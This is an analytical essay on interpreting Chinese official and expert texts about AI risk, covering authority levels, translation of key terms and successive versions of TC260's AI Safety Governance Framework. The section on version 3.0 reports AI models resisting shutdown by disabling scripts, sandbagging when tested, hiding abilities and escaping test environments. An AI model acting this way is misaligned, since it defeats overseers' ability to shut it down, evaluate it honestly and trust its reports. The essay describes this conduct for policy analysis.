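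It is sometimes hard to tell whose authority is behind a text. In mid-November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that AI could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, while other readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Publication in a journal of Qiushi's rank shows that senior editors found the warning acceptable, but not that the Politburo adopted it.

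Texts with little authority are still useful. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that early, unauthoritative commentary indicates domestic pressure on the government, though the government is allowing that pressure. Such commentary also shows the limits of permitted debate. If censors later delete an article, it exceeded those limits.

### American equivalents

An American statute binds everyone it covers until Congress changes it. An executive order binds federal agencies, but the next president can revoke it, as Trump did in January 2025 with Joe Biden's main order on AI. A strategy document, such as the AI Action Plan of July 2025, sets out for agencies what the White House wants but can't appropriate money. A fact sheet is the White House's own summary of an order or a deal, and the other party to the deal has not agreed to the wording. A cabinet member's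 interview commits the administration only until the president contradicts it.

Interviews can contain the most detail. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had had a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up a dialogue, but it gave no agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. China had not confirmed that timetable, as *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* pointed out. Bessent's account was good evidence of what Washington wanted from the talks, but not of what Beijing had accepted.

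Presidential posts are the oddest case because the country's most powerful official writes them in an informal medium. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that on 14 September 2026 Trump posted that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres made only China happy. A foreign analyst who ranked texts only by the author's office would give this post the same weight as a speech by Xi, even though the post gave no agency any instructions.

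A president's phrase can also spread quickly through official channels. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The US-funded broadcaster Voice of America then used the term throughout *US, China plan AI incident channel*, while explaining that it meant AI. Guo Jiakun kept referring to an AI dialogue. The new name is therefore better evidence of the wording Trump prefers than of a shared view of the technology.

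### Can officials grade their warnings?

Ranking texts by authority is useful only if governments choose the level of their statements carefully. The best evidence that China's government does so comes from military crises. Paul Godwin and Alice Miller, writing for the US National Defense University, compiled dated lists of Chinese statements from disputes between 1961 and 2004 to see whether Beijing warns before using force.

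They found that China's protests escalate in rank and in wording. The lowest official protest is a reply at a foreign ministry briefing, followed by a spokesperson's statement, a ministry statement and a government statement. In its wording, China first tells an opponent that it is "playing with fire", then warns that China's "forbearance has limits", and finally promises to counterattack.

China's first complaints in its border crisis with Vietnam came from regional officials in July 1978. By late October the foreign ministry was protesting in its own name, and on 7 November it warned Hanoi not to mistake China's restraint for weakness. On 25 December a People's Daily editorial told Vietnam not to complain later that it had received no clear warning. China attacked on 17 February 1979, and the government itself issued that day's protest.

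Beijing can also keep the authority level of its statements low. In 1991, when Taiwan's main opposition party adopted a platform of independence, People's Daily published nothing specifically about Taiwan above a "commentator article", its lowest authoritative format, and the warnings did not raise the prospect of military intervention. In the far sharper crisis of 1999, after Taiwan's president had described relations with the mainland as "state-to-state", People's Daily revived the byline "Observer", which had not appeared since the 1960s, and senior generals said that the army was ready. China did not use force, and the warnings dropped off after 16 September, once Taiwan's bid for a UN seat had failed and President Clinton had reassured Jiang Zemin, then China's leader.

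Very strong warnings preceded a war in one case and a retreat in the other. They showed that Beijing was serious, but its next step depended partly on what its opponents did. Godwin and Miller already knew how each crisis had ended when they identified its turning points. Their cases are therefore better evidence that Chinese officials calibrate their words than that a reader at the time could have forecast the outcome.

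The stock phrases also appear in minor commentary, where they mean much less, so an analyst should check the source before the theme. Remarks reported only by foreign media need care because Beijing has not vetted the wording or the translation. Formats also go out of use. None of this is peculiar to China. American officials similarly move from saying that no option is off the table to saying that the military option is on the table.

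These warnings are threats, while most statements on AI are meant to reassure, and Godwin and Miller's list of phrases has no established counterpart for AI, but their method still applies. Guo's reply to Bloomberg belongs at the lowest level of authority. If his words about AI getting out of control appeared unchanged in a government statement, the rise in level would itself be evidence.

### Committees and ministries

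Most texts below the level of a leader's speech have many authors. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces finished rules back to their origins and describes a "policy funnel" in which think tanks, academics and government advisers supply many of the ideas, and party and state bodies select and rework them.

Rules can change considerably between the draft and the final version. In April 2023 China's cyberspace regulator published its own draft rules for generative AI, which would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. Seven agencies, including those for economic planning and science, issued the final version in July. The text they agreed on required companies only to take effective measures to improve the data. Someone who read the draft as the state's intent would have overestimated how strict the state meant to be.

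TC260, the standards committee, has also included warnings about extreme risks in some documents and left them out of others. In February 2024 it issued a technical document that advised AI providers to watch for deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons. It then began turning the document into a national standard, which would have more authority, but the first draft, in May, did not mention these long-term risks. Later that year TC260 covered them at length in the first AI Safety Governance Framework, which is only guidance. Outsiders can't tell why the draft standard omitted the warnings without seeing the drafting records. Other agencies or companies may have objected to including them. The drafters may equally have left them out because nobody had a good test for self-replication. Ng noted that concrete testing requirements were lacking.

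When a framework gives development and security equal weight and then calls innovation the first priority, it can be hard to tell whether one author held both views or two agencies each insisted on a clause.

A text can also be one agency's attempt to win an ongoing argument. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, published an article on AI on 13 September 2026 calling for more party control and stricter government supervision, both of which would probably give his ministry more work and influence. Experts compete in this way too. After the government announced plans for a national AI law, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and a group led by the law professor Zhang Linghan each wrote a model version with special requirements for large AI systems. Foreigners can easily mistake such drafts for bills. Ng reported that a senior official of the legislature meanwhile seemed to prefer applying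 existing rules flexibly and trying out policies locally.

### Who is meant to read it

Chen's article, addressed to officials, appeared in the state magazine China Cyberspace. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) called it the most detailed and highest-level account so far of how Beijing sees AI's security risks. The next day, Guo told foreign reporters that fear-mongering would hamper global governance.

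Chen listed six threats, which World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* set out one by one:

- hostile forces using fake video and audio to undermine political security
- cheaper and more powerful cyberattacks
- espionage on a larger scale
- countries with a lead in AI using controls and closed standards to keep it
- AI developing faster than the state's methods of governing it
- changes in warfare

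Loss of control has no heading of its own. Chen named the American models Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as new dangers to China's networks. A foreigner who read only the ministry's English transcripts would have missed how much Chen worried about the party's hold on power.

Domestic texts are more revealing about priorities because their readers have to act on them, but they are biased towards the leader's known views and the author's own job. A minister writing for party members has to show loyalty, and the translation by Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, begins with a long, eight-part exposition of Xi's statements on AI. Domestic texts may also be written with foreign readers in mind. Chen knew that foreigners would read the article, and the law professor Henry Gao told the newspaper that the article drew a red line before the talks with Washington.

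Comparing two versions of a text can separate what an author tells everyone from what he tells one audience. In early 2026 People's Daily (2026) interviewed Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Zeng said it would be better to slow down slightly and build a firm foundation for safety than to rush and risk leading humanity into irreparable danger. China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, ran the interview for foreign readers as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with a note that the views were not necessarily its own. The English headline kept the preference for slowing down, but the text changed who was responsible. In Chinese, the duty not to develop superintelligence recklessly falls especially on "developed countries" with advanced technology, while in English it falls on countries with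 advanced AI. China calls itself a developing country, so a Chinese reader would take the sentence as a demand on the United States, while a foreign reader would think Zeng was also talking about China.

No Chinese official has to act on a text that appears only in English, and its readers are the people its author hopes to persuade. An analyst should look for a Chinese version and check where it ran. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote in an English essay, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, that Beijing had repeatedly shown itself open to dialogue on AI safety. This is an advocate's description of the government to foreigners, and it would be stronger evidence if she had made the same case to officials at home.

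### Do the scientists mean it?

Some American policymakers suspect that Chinese warnings about AI are meant only for foreign audiences. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* makes a good case against this, using statements by three prominent scientists. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, wrote in 2015 that machines might surpass the human brain, and that it was unclear whether they would be angels or devils. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua told a Chinese internet conference in 2022 that people had already lost control of AI systems, even though the systems were still rudimentary. Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate.

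Most of this material is in Chinese, on local platforms, and much of it comes from speeches given to entirely Chinese audiences and never promoted abroad. It would be a poor way to deceive foreigners. Intellectuals also have considerable freedom to speak on their own subject where the leadership has not settled its view, so what they say probably reflects what they think.

The essay concedes that some scientists act as mouthpieces and that others may want to be counted among the world's farsighted technologists. Zhang is chief scientist at a company that sells AI security products. The scientists' conduct helps to tell them apart. Zhou's laboratory does much of China's best work testing AI for dangerous abilities, while Huang's institute has not been a major source of safety research. Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but later said that the answer to a sharper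 spear was a stronger shield.

Even sincere statements by scientists are only indirect evidence about the state. They show which ideas are entering Sheehan's funnel, and the outlets that publish them show what censors tolerate. People's Daily printed Zeng's preference for slowing down, and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) announced in Chinese a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists on AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse. The government clearly permits such views but has not promised to act on them.

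Think tanks are closer to the state, though their independence varies. Just before the May summit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which is affiliated with Chen's ministry, published an essay warning that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. The essay argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective governance. Four months later, the minister emphasised hostile foreigners. The ministry may hold both views, or the institute may have published the essay to help prepare for the summit.

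### Sorting MIRI's list

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), last updated on 13 October, has thirteen entries of statements that MIRI says demonstrate a Chinese desire to coordinate on AI.

| Speaker | Entries | Authority | Main audience | Independence |
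|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi, Premier Li Qiang and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang on AI governance | 3 | Very high, without legal force | International conferences in Shanghai and Davos | One shared position |
| Foreign ministry and UN ambassador | 2 | Middling | Foreign governments | Mostly the same position |
| Xi, with Biden, on nuclear weapons | 1 | Very high | The United States | Separate, and specific |
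| TC260's framework | 1 | Guidance | Chinese developers | Largely separate |
| Bletchley Declaration of 2023 | 1 | Joint text, not binding | Governments at a summit | Low, since thirty countries shared the wording |
| China's AI safety institute, Zeng Yi and other scholars | 5 | None for the state | Mostly foreigners | Overlapping, as Zeng has three entries and helps lead the institute |

The thirteen entries amount to about five separate pieces of evidence. Godwin and Miller observed that Chinese leaders are all expected to convey the same position on foreign policy, so a speech by Ding adds little to one by Xi. A spokesperson repeating a phrase also adds little. Only the TC260 entry comes from a text written mainly for people in China.

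MIRI's case is stronger than this might suggest. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, told Congress in 2025 that he suspected China was having no parallel conversation about AI's risks. Showing that the statements exist is enough to counter that belief, and MIRI gives the speaker, occasion and source for each. MIRI also corrects its own work. In July it introduced Xi's speech as a warning that AI "could escape human control", but the October version quotes the speech without that description and adds the framework.

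The list omits some of the best evidence for MIRI's view: the third plenum's study materials, which have far more authority than a panel discussion, and Zeng's interview in People's Daily, which reached a domestic audience.

MIRI's update also omits material that doesn't help its argument. It quotes Xi's July speech only as far as his hope that AI will always be under human control. According to Mint, Xi's next sentence called for joint opposition to "overstretching the national security concept", a criticism of American chip controls. Xi was therefore pressing a grievance as well, though this doesn't negate the concern about control. The update also leaves out Chen's article, published a month earlier.

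The memo can mislead most easily by listing leaders and scientists together, because a hurried reader may conclude that the Chinese state fears human extinction and wants a treaty to prevent it. Zeng, who talks about extinction, can't commit the government. Xi can, but in these quotations he talks about governance, early warning and human control. The sorted list supports a narrower conclusion. China's top leaders have publicly and repeatedly endorsed international rules for AI, so they would be unlikely to flatly refuse an American offer to talk. A standards committee takes loss of control seriously enough to describe it to developers, and several prominent scientists fear something worse. Apart from the agreement on nuclear weapons, no entry includes a limit that China would accept on its own AI.

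## What do the key words mean in the original language?

MIRI quotes Chinese officials in English, as do most people who argue about the officials' statements. These arguments often depend on four Chinese terms that have no exact English equivalent: *anquan*, *kekong*, *shikong* and *tongyong rengong zhineng*.

### Four terms and their range

*Anquan* (安全) means both safety, as in protection from accidents, and security, as in protection from enemies. Sheehan (2024) says in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that this blurs together the extreme risks that Western researchers discuss as "AI safety", the cybersecurity of AI models, and the policing of political content. When the context doesn't make the meaning clear, he writes "safety/security".

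Even titles vary in translation. Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), published in a state newspaper, calls TC260's second framework the "AI Safety Governance Framework". CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* (2025) calls it a "Security" framework, which suggests a document about cybersecurity. The Chinese name of the country's network of AI safety institutions, as given in a 2025 report by the technology site IT之家, puts development before *anquan*, but the network's own English name, the China AI Safety & Development Association, puts safety first.

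In his Shanghai speech of July 2026, Xi Jinping asked how to guarantee *anquan*, which can mean either "security" or "safety", when algorithms take part in decisions. The official translation, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), uses "security". *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), which the AI model Claude translated and the newsletter Sinocism edited, uses "safety". "Security" suggests protection against an attacker, while "safety" suggests protection against a malfunction.

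A later sentence changes more in translation. Xi said that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan* (发展和安全并重), which the official translators translated as "China lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". This loses the balance between the two aims and makes China look more cautious in English than in Chinese. The translators may have wanted that effect, or just a smoother sentence.

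The surrounding text often narrows a word's meaning. In the official English translation, the party's third plenum in 2024 called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal translation, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", sounds more like a plan for regulators. He concluded that *anquan* here referred to large-scale threats to the public, because the clause follows mentions of food, drug and biological safety, and a separate section covers AI-generated content.

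*Kekong* (可控) means controllable, but does not specify by whom. A government expert committee used the phrase *anquan, kekao, kekong* in its 2019 principles for AI governance. DigiChina's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* translates this as "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable", while the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) chose "safety, reliability and controllability". Sheehan thought that senior leaders used the phrase mostly to mean national security and China's sovereign control over the technology.

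Two texts from 2021 show how different the meanings of "controllable" can be. The same expert committee explained controllability as people's right to refuse an AI service, withdraw from it or shut the system down. *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China* (Liu, Yang and Gao, 2021) appeared in a collection of studies on AI that is *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), or self-reliant and controllable, a phrase for technology that China can build and run without foreign suppliers. "We will ensure that AI is controllable" could therefore mean that people will be able to shut AI systems down, or that China will be able to build and run them without foreign suppliers.

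*Shikong* (失控) means getting out of control, and Chinese speakers use it for skidding cars and rioting crowds as well as machines. In Shanghai, Xi called for better measures to *fangfan shikong* (防范失控), "guard against loss of control". The Chinese phrase has no subject or object, so the reader has to decide who might lose control of what. In July, MIRI read it to mean that AI could escape human control. That reading is reasonable, since Xi asked elsewhere in the speech for AI to stay under human control, but the phrase could also cover misuse spreading faster than regulators can contain it.

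The ambiguity also matters for TC260's framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identified loss of control over AI as a growing concern in the framework's second edition. But loss of control over knowledge of weapons can occur even when the AI system obeys its user perfectly, because the danger lies in what the user learns.

*Tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) is the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. But *tongyong* alone means "general-purpose", which describes any chatbot. Xiao Qian wrote that the heads of leading laboratories in both countries were talking more openly about preparing for the AGI era, and the Chinese version of her article uses *tongyong rengong zhineng*. If a translator rendered the phrase as "the era of general-purpose AI", the laboratory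 heads would seem to be preparing for technology that already existed. A translator could also make the opposite mistake with the call Sheehan found in People's Daily for the safety of "general-purpose large models". Translating that phrase as "AGI" would wrongly suggest that the party's main newspaper was planning for AGI, which it hadn't mentioned.

### When wording is fixed

Many of these words appear in set phrases, or *tifa* (提法). The Chinese Communist Party uses them deliberately and never wastefully, according to China Media Project's *Watchwords* (2012). The standard study is Schoenhals's *Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics* (1992). China Heritage's *Watching China Watching* quotes his description of regulated language as "a form of power managed and manipulated by the state".

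Howard Wang of RAND, an American research organisation, updated the method for the Xi era in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (2025). He described how leaders argue over a phrase in internal channels and announce it publicly once they agree. He gave four marks of a set phrase: officials repeat it word for word, its authority comes from the leadership, party bodies distribute it, and it often reconciles two aims that seem to conflict.

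Officials repeat a leader's phrase to show loyalty, a practice called *biaotai* (表态). One local official told the sociologist Xueguang Zhou that a report was no good if it left out the projects superiors had designated, however much work it described. Repetition therefore shows mainly that officials know what their superiors expect. Counting a word within one document is even less useful. Analysts treated the 91 appearances of *anquan* in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in 2017, as significant, though a party newspaper had warned in 2012 against judging the leadership's priorities by word counts.

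A change of wording can reveal more. In 2002 Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, called development the party's "first priority". In 2014 Xi began trying out slogans such as "equal emphasis on development and security". Other leaders rarely repeated them, and the five-year plan adopted in 2016 still put development first. In 2020 the leadership collectively endorsed an "integrated approach to development and security". Wang found 40 uses of this phrase in Chinese newspapers in 2019, 655 in 2020 and 1,594 in 2021.

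This history makes Guo Jiakun's "equal emphasis on development and security" less informative about AI, because the party applies the same formula to the whole economy. Party writers also routinely call development the "first priority" (第一要务) and national security the "top priority" (头等大事), so TC260 was probably using standard party language when it combined equal weight with a "first priority".

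Wang's method has a serious limitation for forecasting, because he could see the six years of resistance only after they had ended. An analyst in 2014 would have found several slogans and no reliable sign of which would last.

A new phrase may also have little to do with policy. Leaders coin phrases partly to secure their place in history, as The China Story's *Destiny's Mixed Metaphors* explains. According to Hong Kong Free Press' *China Discourse Report* (2019), the main question about official language in 2018 was whether the party would shorten the long name of Xi's doctrine, putting it on a par with "Mao Zedong Thought". A shorter name would have revealed something about Xi's standing, but nothing about what any ministry had to do. A new phrase is better evidence of a new policy if it enters a document that the leaders approved collectively, such as a five-year plan, and an agency then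 receives a task, a budget or a deadline.

### "Under human control", from 2021 to 2026

The promise to keep AI "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下) is old enough to test in this way. An early version comes from the expert committee's norms of September 2021, translated in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). The norms applied to everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI, but had no penalties. The main later statements are these:

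- 18 July 2023: China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that "risks beyond human control" must not occur and that people must be able to "press the stop button". Zhang (2023), in *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, also asked leading companies to avoid risky technologies.
- 18 October 2023: Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) records. In the English text from China's Ministry of Commerce, "R&D entities" should keep AI under human control. The Chinese text likewise puts the task on developers.
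- 16 November 2024: Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).
- September 2025: Vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu linked the phrase to preventing lethal autonomous weapons, according to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*.
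- 11 March 2026: A defence ministry spokesperson, Jiang Bin, said that all relevant weapon systems must stay under human control "to avoid technological runaway". Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) notes that he was answering a question about American military demands on AI companies.
- 17 July 2026: Xi, in Shanghai, addressed the phrase to all countries and added laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Chinese Foreign Ministry quoted him in August without adding anything to the phrase.
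- Late September 2026: In Washington, Xi said that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, as Mint reported.
- 19 November 2026: Xi told President Trump in Shenzhen that China and the United States should strengthen "communication and coordination" to this end, according to Global Times (2026), which took its account from Xinhua.

The core wording hardly changed, but it gained authority and was directed at different parties. The most informative change came in October 2023, when Xi adopted the phrase and turned an expert committee's principle into the leader's position. In 2023, developers were supposed to keep control. By late 2026, Xi was describing control as a shared responsibility of China and the United States, which was new, but he didn't say what either country would have to do.

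None of these statements created an enforceable duty. The nuclear statement comes closest to limiting what a government may do, but neither side offered a way to check it. An English text from Fudan University quotes Xi's July sentence and then cites China's generative AI rules as part of the country's record of coordinating development and security. Those rules date from July 2023, before Xi adopted the phrase, so they can't have resulted from it.

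Later rules, such as the May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, are more plausible candidates. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao (2026) interprets three regulatory developments in July 2026 as a move from broad principles to operational rules. But Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents the May guidelines as part of the "AI plus" plan to spread the technology through the economy. The phrase and the guidelines may share a cause without one having led to the other.

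### The same trouble in English

British and American officials also use words whose meanings shift. When Britain held its AI Safety Summit in 2023, "safety" referred mainly to severe risks from the most advanced models. Sheehan points out that others in AI policy consider that focus a distraction from present harms such as biased sentencing algorithms. The British institute founded to test for those severe risks now has "Security" in its name (Dong, 2026, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*). Bessent promised Congress "safety", but his aim for the talks with China was to keep powerful models from non-state actors, which many people would call "security". A Chinese translator could use *anquan* for both words.

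The meaning of "frontier" varies between documents and over time. In the declaration from the British summit, it refers to the most capable AI models, so the models it covers change each year. In the official English of Xi's speech, "this frontier technology" means AI in general. Sheehan quotes a People's Daily article calling for research into "frontier safety technology", which could mean ways of making the most capable models safe or the latest safety methods.

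"Responsible" commits a government to even less. China's 2019 principles have "responsible AI" in their title and cover topics from harmony to privacy. After the 2024 nuclear agreement, the White House reported that both presidents wanted to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible" way, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Xi's 2023 initiative had asked major powers to take a "prudent and responsible" (慎重负责) attitude to military AI. Washington may have accepted Beijing's wording, or the two sides may have chosen it because it ruled nothing out. China sent a delegation to the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, but according to Global Times (2024), its foreign ministry described the goal as "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security".

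### Checking a phrase

An analyst can check most phrases in four steps. One example is the Foreign Ministry's August 2026 statement that countries should "ensure that AI is secure and controllable".

1. Find the original. The sentence repeats a heading from Xi's July speech, where the Chinese is *quebao anquan kekong* (确保安全可控).
2. Compare translations. "Safe and controllable" would be equally accurate, so no argument should rest on "secure". If only one translation exists, a language model can produce another in minutes, though it may miss that a phrase is a *tifa*.
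3. Search for earlier uses, in Chinese. *Anquan kekong* is one of the eight principles of 2019, and it appears again in the May 2026 guidelines on AI agents.
4. Note which body introduced the wording. The 2019 principles came from an expert committee that advised the government and could not bind companies.

The phrase was at least seven years old when the ministry used it, so an analyst would be wrong to read it as a response to the AI models of 2026. The monitoring and emergency systems that Xi listed under the same heading deserve more attention, because outsiders can check whether China builds them.

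## Do official texts show real concern about catastrophic risk?

China's most detailed official account of AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the standards committee, published version 1.0 in September 2024, version 2.0 a year later and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The structure has changed little, so a reader can see what TC260 added each year and whether its remedies kept pace with its warnings.

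### Three versions of one framework

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, oversaw the project. For version 1.0, TC260 gathered views from across the Chinese AI community, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The national computer emergency response centre organised the work on version 2.0, and Sheehan and Singer found leading laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei in its acknowledgements. For version 3.0, TC260 worked with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology support centre, research institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The South Korean news site OhmyNews counts 26 contributors. Some of the companies that would have to follow the Framework therefore help to write it, which makes it better informed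 but also lets them object to expensive requirements.

The passages on loss of control changed the most:

| Version | The danger | Main countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | A future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control | Emergency controls for AI in government, infrastructure and other key sectors |
| 2.0 (2025) | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Human control at critical stages, circuit breakers, "one-click control" |
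| 3.0 (2026) | Some models have already resisted shutdown, hidden their abilities from testers or broken out of test environments | Few permissions for AI agents, human approval of risky actions, testing throughout a model's life |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of control last among 26 risks, under the heading of ethics. It ends with a table that pairs each risk with technical remedies, and the only remedy given for loss of control is emergency management for AI in key sectors. That might help a hospital whose diagnostic system had failed, but it would do little to stop a system that was copying itself to other computers.

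A year later they made preventing loss of control one of the Framework's principles and suggested circuit breakers for extreme situations. These work only if the AI system doesn't interfere with them. In version 3.0, TC260 cited reports that some models had rewritten or disabled their shutdown scripts, which is evidence against its own earlier remedy. According to OhmyNews, the newer remedy would give each AI agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, require a person to approve its riskiest actions, and have its operator cancel its credentials when retiring it.

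Version 3.0 also covers models that deceive their evaluators, which version 1.0 does not. It says that some models recognise when they are being tested and then perform worse on purpose or conceal what they have done. Others have broken into real outside systems to improve their scores. A developer who tests a model that hides its abilities may wrongly conclude that it is harmless. TC260 listed this behaviour with invented facts as a model defect, which suggests that it had come to see such deception as an engineering problem.

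The countermeasures still depend heavily on testing. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, quoted in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), said version 3.0 combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Testing a model repeatedly and in different settings makes deception harder to keep up, but a model could mislead all three sets of assessors if they used similar tests.

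The 2026 preface to version 3.0 warns that AI has begun to improve itself, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Chinese researchers had discussed this idea for years. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs a large AI laboratory and had lectured the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper arguing that a self-improving system would have catastrophic results unless people took sufficient countermeasures. By 2024, according to Sheehan, Gao was calling artificial general intelligence a distant possibility. The preface is therefore more urgent than the recent view of Gao, who helped introduce the idea.

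Between 2024 and 2025, the drafters improved their explanation of the weapons risk but kept a central remedy the same. Version 1.0 states that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert would need to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), published in China Daily, reports the reasons given in version 2.0: models train on broad datasets that may contain basic weapons knowledge, and some can also look up documents while they answer. Both versions tell developers to exclude sensitive weapons data from training. This helps with models that anyone can download, because removing the safeguards can't expose information the model never learned. But it doesn't prevent a model from looking the information up, which is the risk added in version 2.0.

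The opening principles also changed. In version 1.0, TC260 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individuals' rights. By 2026 the list included risks to human survival and development, and the committee also promised to study common norms for dealing with AI's "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险). This promise commits TC260 to very little, but the phrase "catastrophic risks" does not appear in version 1.0.

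### What technical detail can prove

A government that only wanted to look responsible could stop at a general warning, because foreign journalists will quote "human control" and ignore a paragraph about shutdown scripts. Fewer people read technical detail, but developers, testers and other regulators can use it, and it gives outsiders more to check. The timing of the releases also suggests a domestic audience. Sheehan and Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, note that the CAC released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, although the United Nations General Assembly was only a week away. TC260 released version 3.0 at the same annual event.

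Some of the detail in version 3.0 is awkward for China. TC260 criticised closed models, which the leading American companies favour, because outsiders can't easily audit their safety rules. But it also conceded that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that nobody can repair every copy after release. China specialises in open models, so a committee concerned only with the industry's image would probably have left this out. TC260 was more self-interested elsewhere. As it had in 2024, it classed other countries' export controls, a trade grievance, as one of AI's inherent security risks, alongside technical faults.

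However, experts can produce technical detail with little effort. The passage on shutdown and deception relies on industry reports and names no model or developer, so the drafters may have learned about these incidents as any foreign researcher would. Detail can also bring benefits abroad. According to Alex Colville of the China Media Project, an expert commentary on version 2.0 said that it would help to "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so help Chinese AI expand overseas. Geopolitechs suggests that the CAC, which has been in no hurry to issue binding rules since its measures on generative AI, updates the Framework every year to keep its influence.

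An analyst therefore has to separate what the drafters believe from what the leadership would do. Suppose, to use invented figures, that drafters would write such a passage 60 per cent of the time if they believed that models deceive evaluators, and 10 per cent of the time if they didn't. The likelihood ratio for that belief is then 6. The ratio may be only about 1.2 for the claim that China's leaders would delay a profitable model because of this danger, since leaders who would never do so had little reason to stop a committee from publishing guidance. An analyst who applied the higher ratio to both claims would badly overestimate the leadership's concern.

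### What the party leadership has endorsed

Party leaders have written much less about AI than TC260 has, but their texts bind far more officials. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) pointed out that the Third Plenum's call for AI safety oversight in July 2024 was a single clause in a decision with few specifics. The study guide that Xi co-edited added that safety must not be sacrificed for development, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. Another official explainer mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and "norms of international relations", but Sheehan found no explicit reference in it to the extreme risks that Western researchers discuss.

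Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, was the official best placed to act on the clause. In an interview with Xinhua on 12 August 2024, he said that China would strengthen its own large models and computing power, guide the use of AI in various sectors, and protect safety by developing standards. AI Safety in China reported these goals in that order. The order may mean little, but Zhuang evidently didn't take the plenum's decision as an instruction to slow anything down. Sheehan reports that Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

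The Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so leaders, held a study session on AI on 25 April 2025. According to the official account, Xi told them that AI brought unprecedented opportunities, risks and challenges. He called for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Most of the account is about other matters, mainly self-reliance in chips and software and the use of AI in industry.

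Xi asked for the same three systems in his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The request was by then at least 15 months old, and repeating it may mean that he was not yet satisfied with what officials had built. In a more revealing passage, Xi told the authorities to pay close attention to both the "intrinsic" and the "derivative" risks of AI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. These are TC260's categories. The committee added the second, which covers wider effects such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies, only in version 2.0 of its framework, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains.

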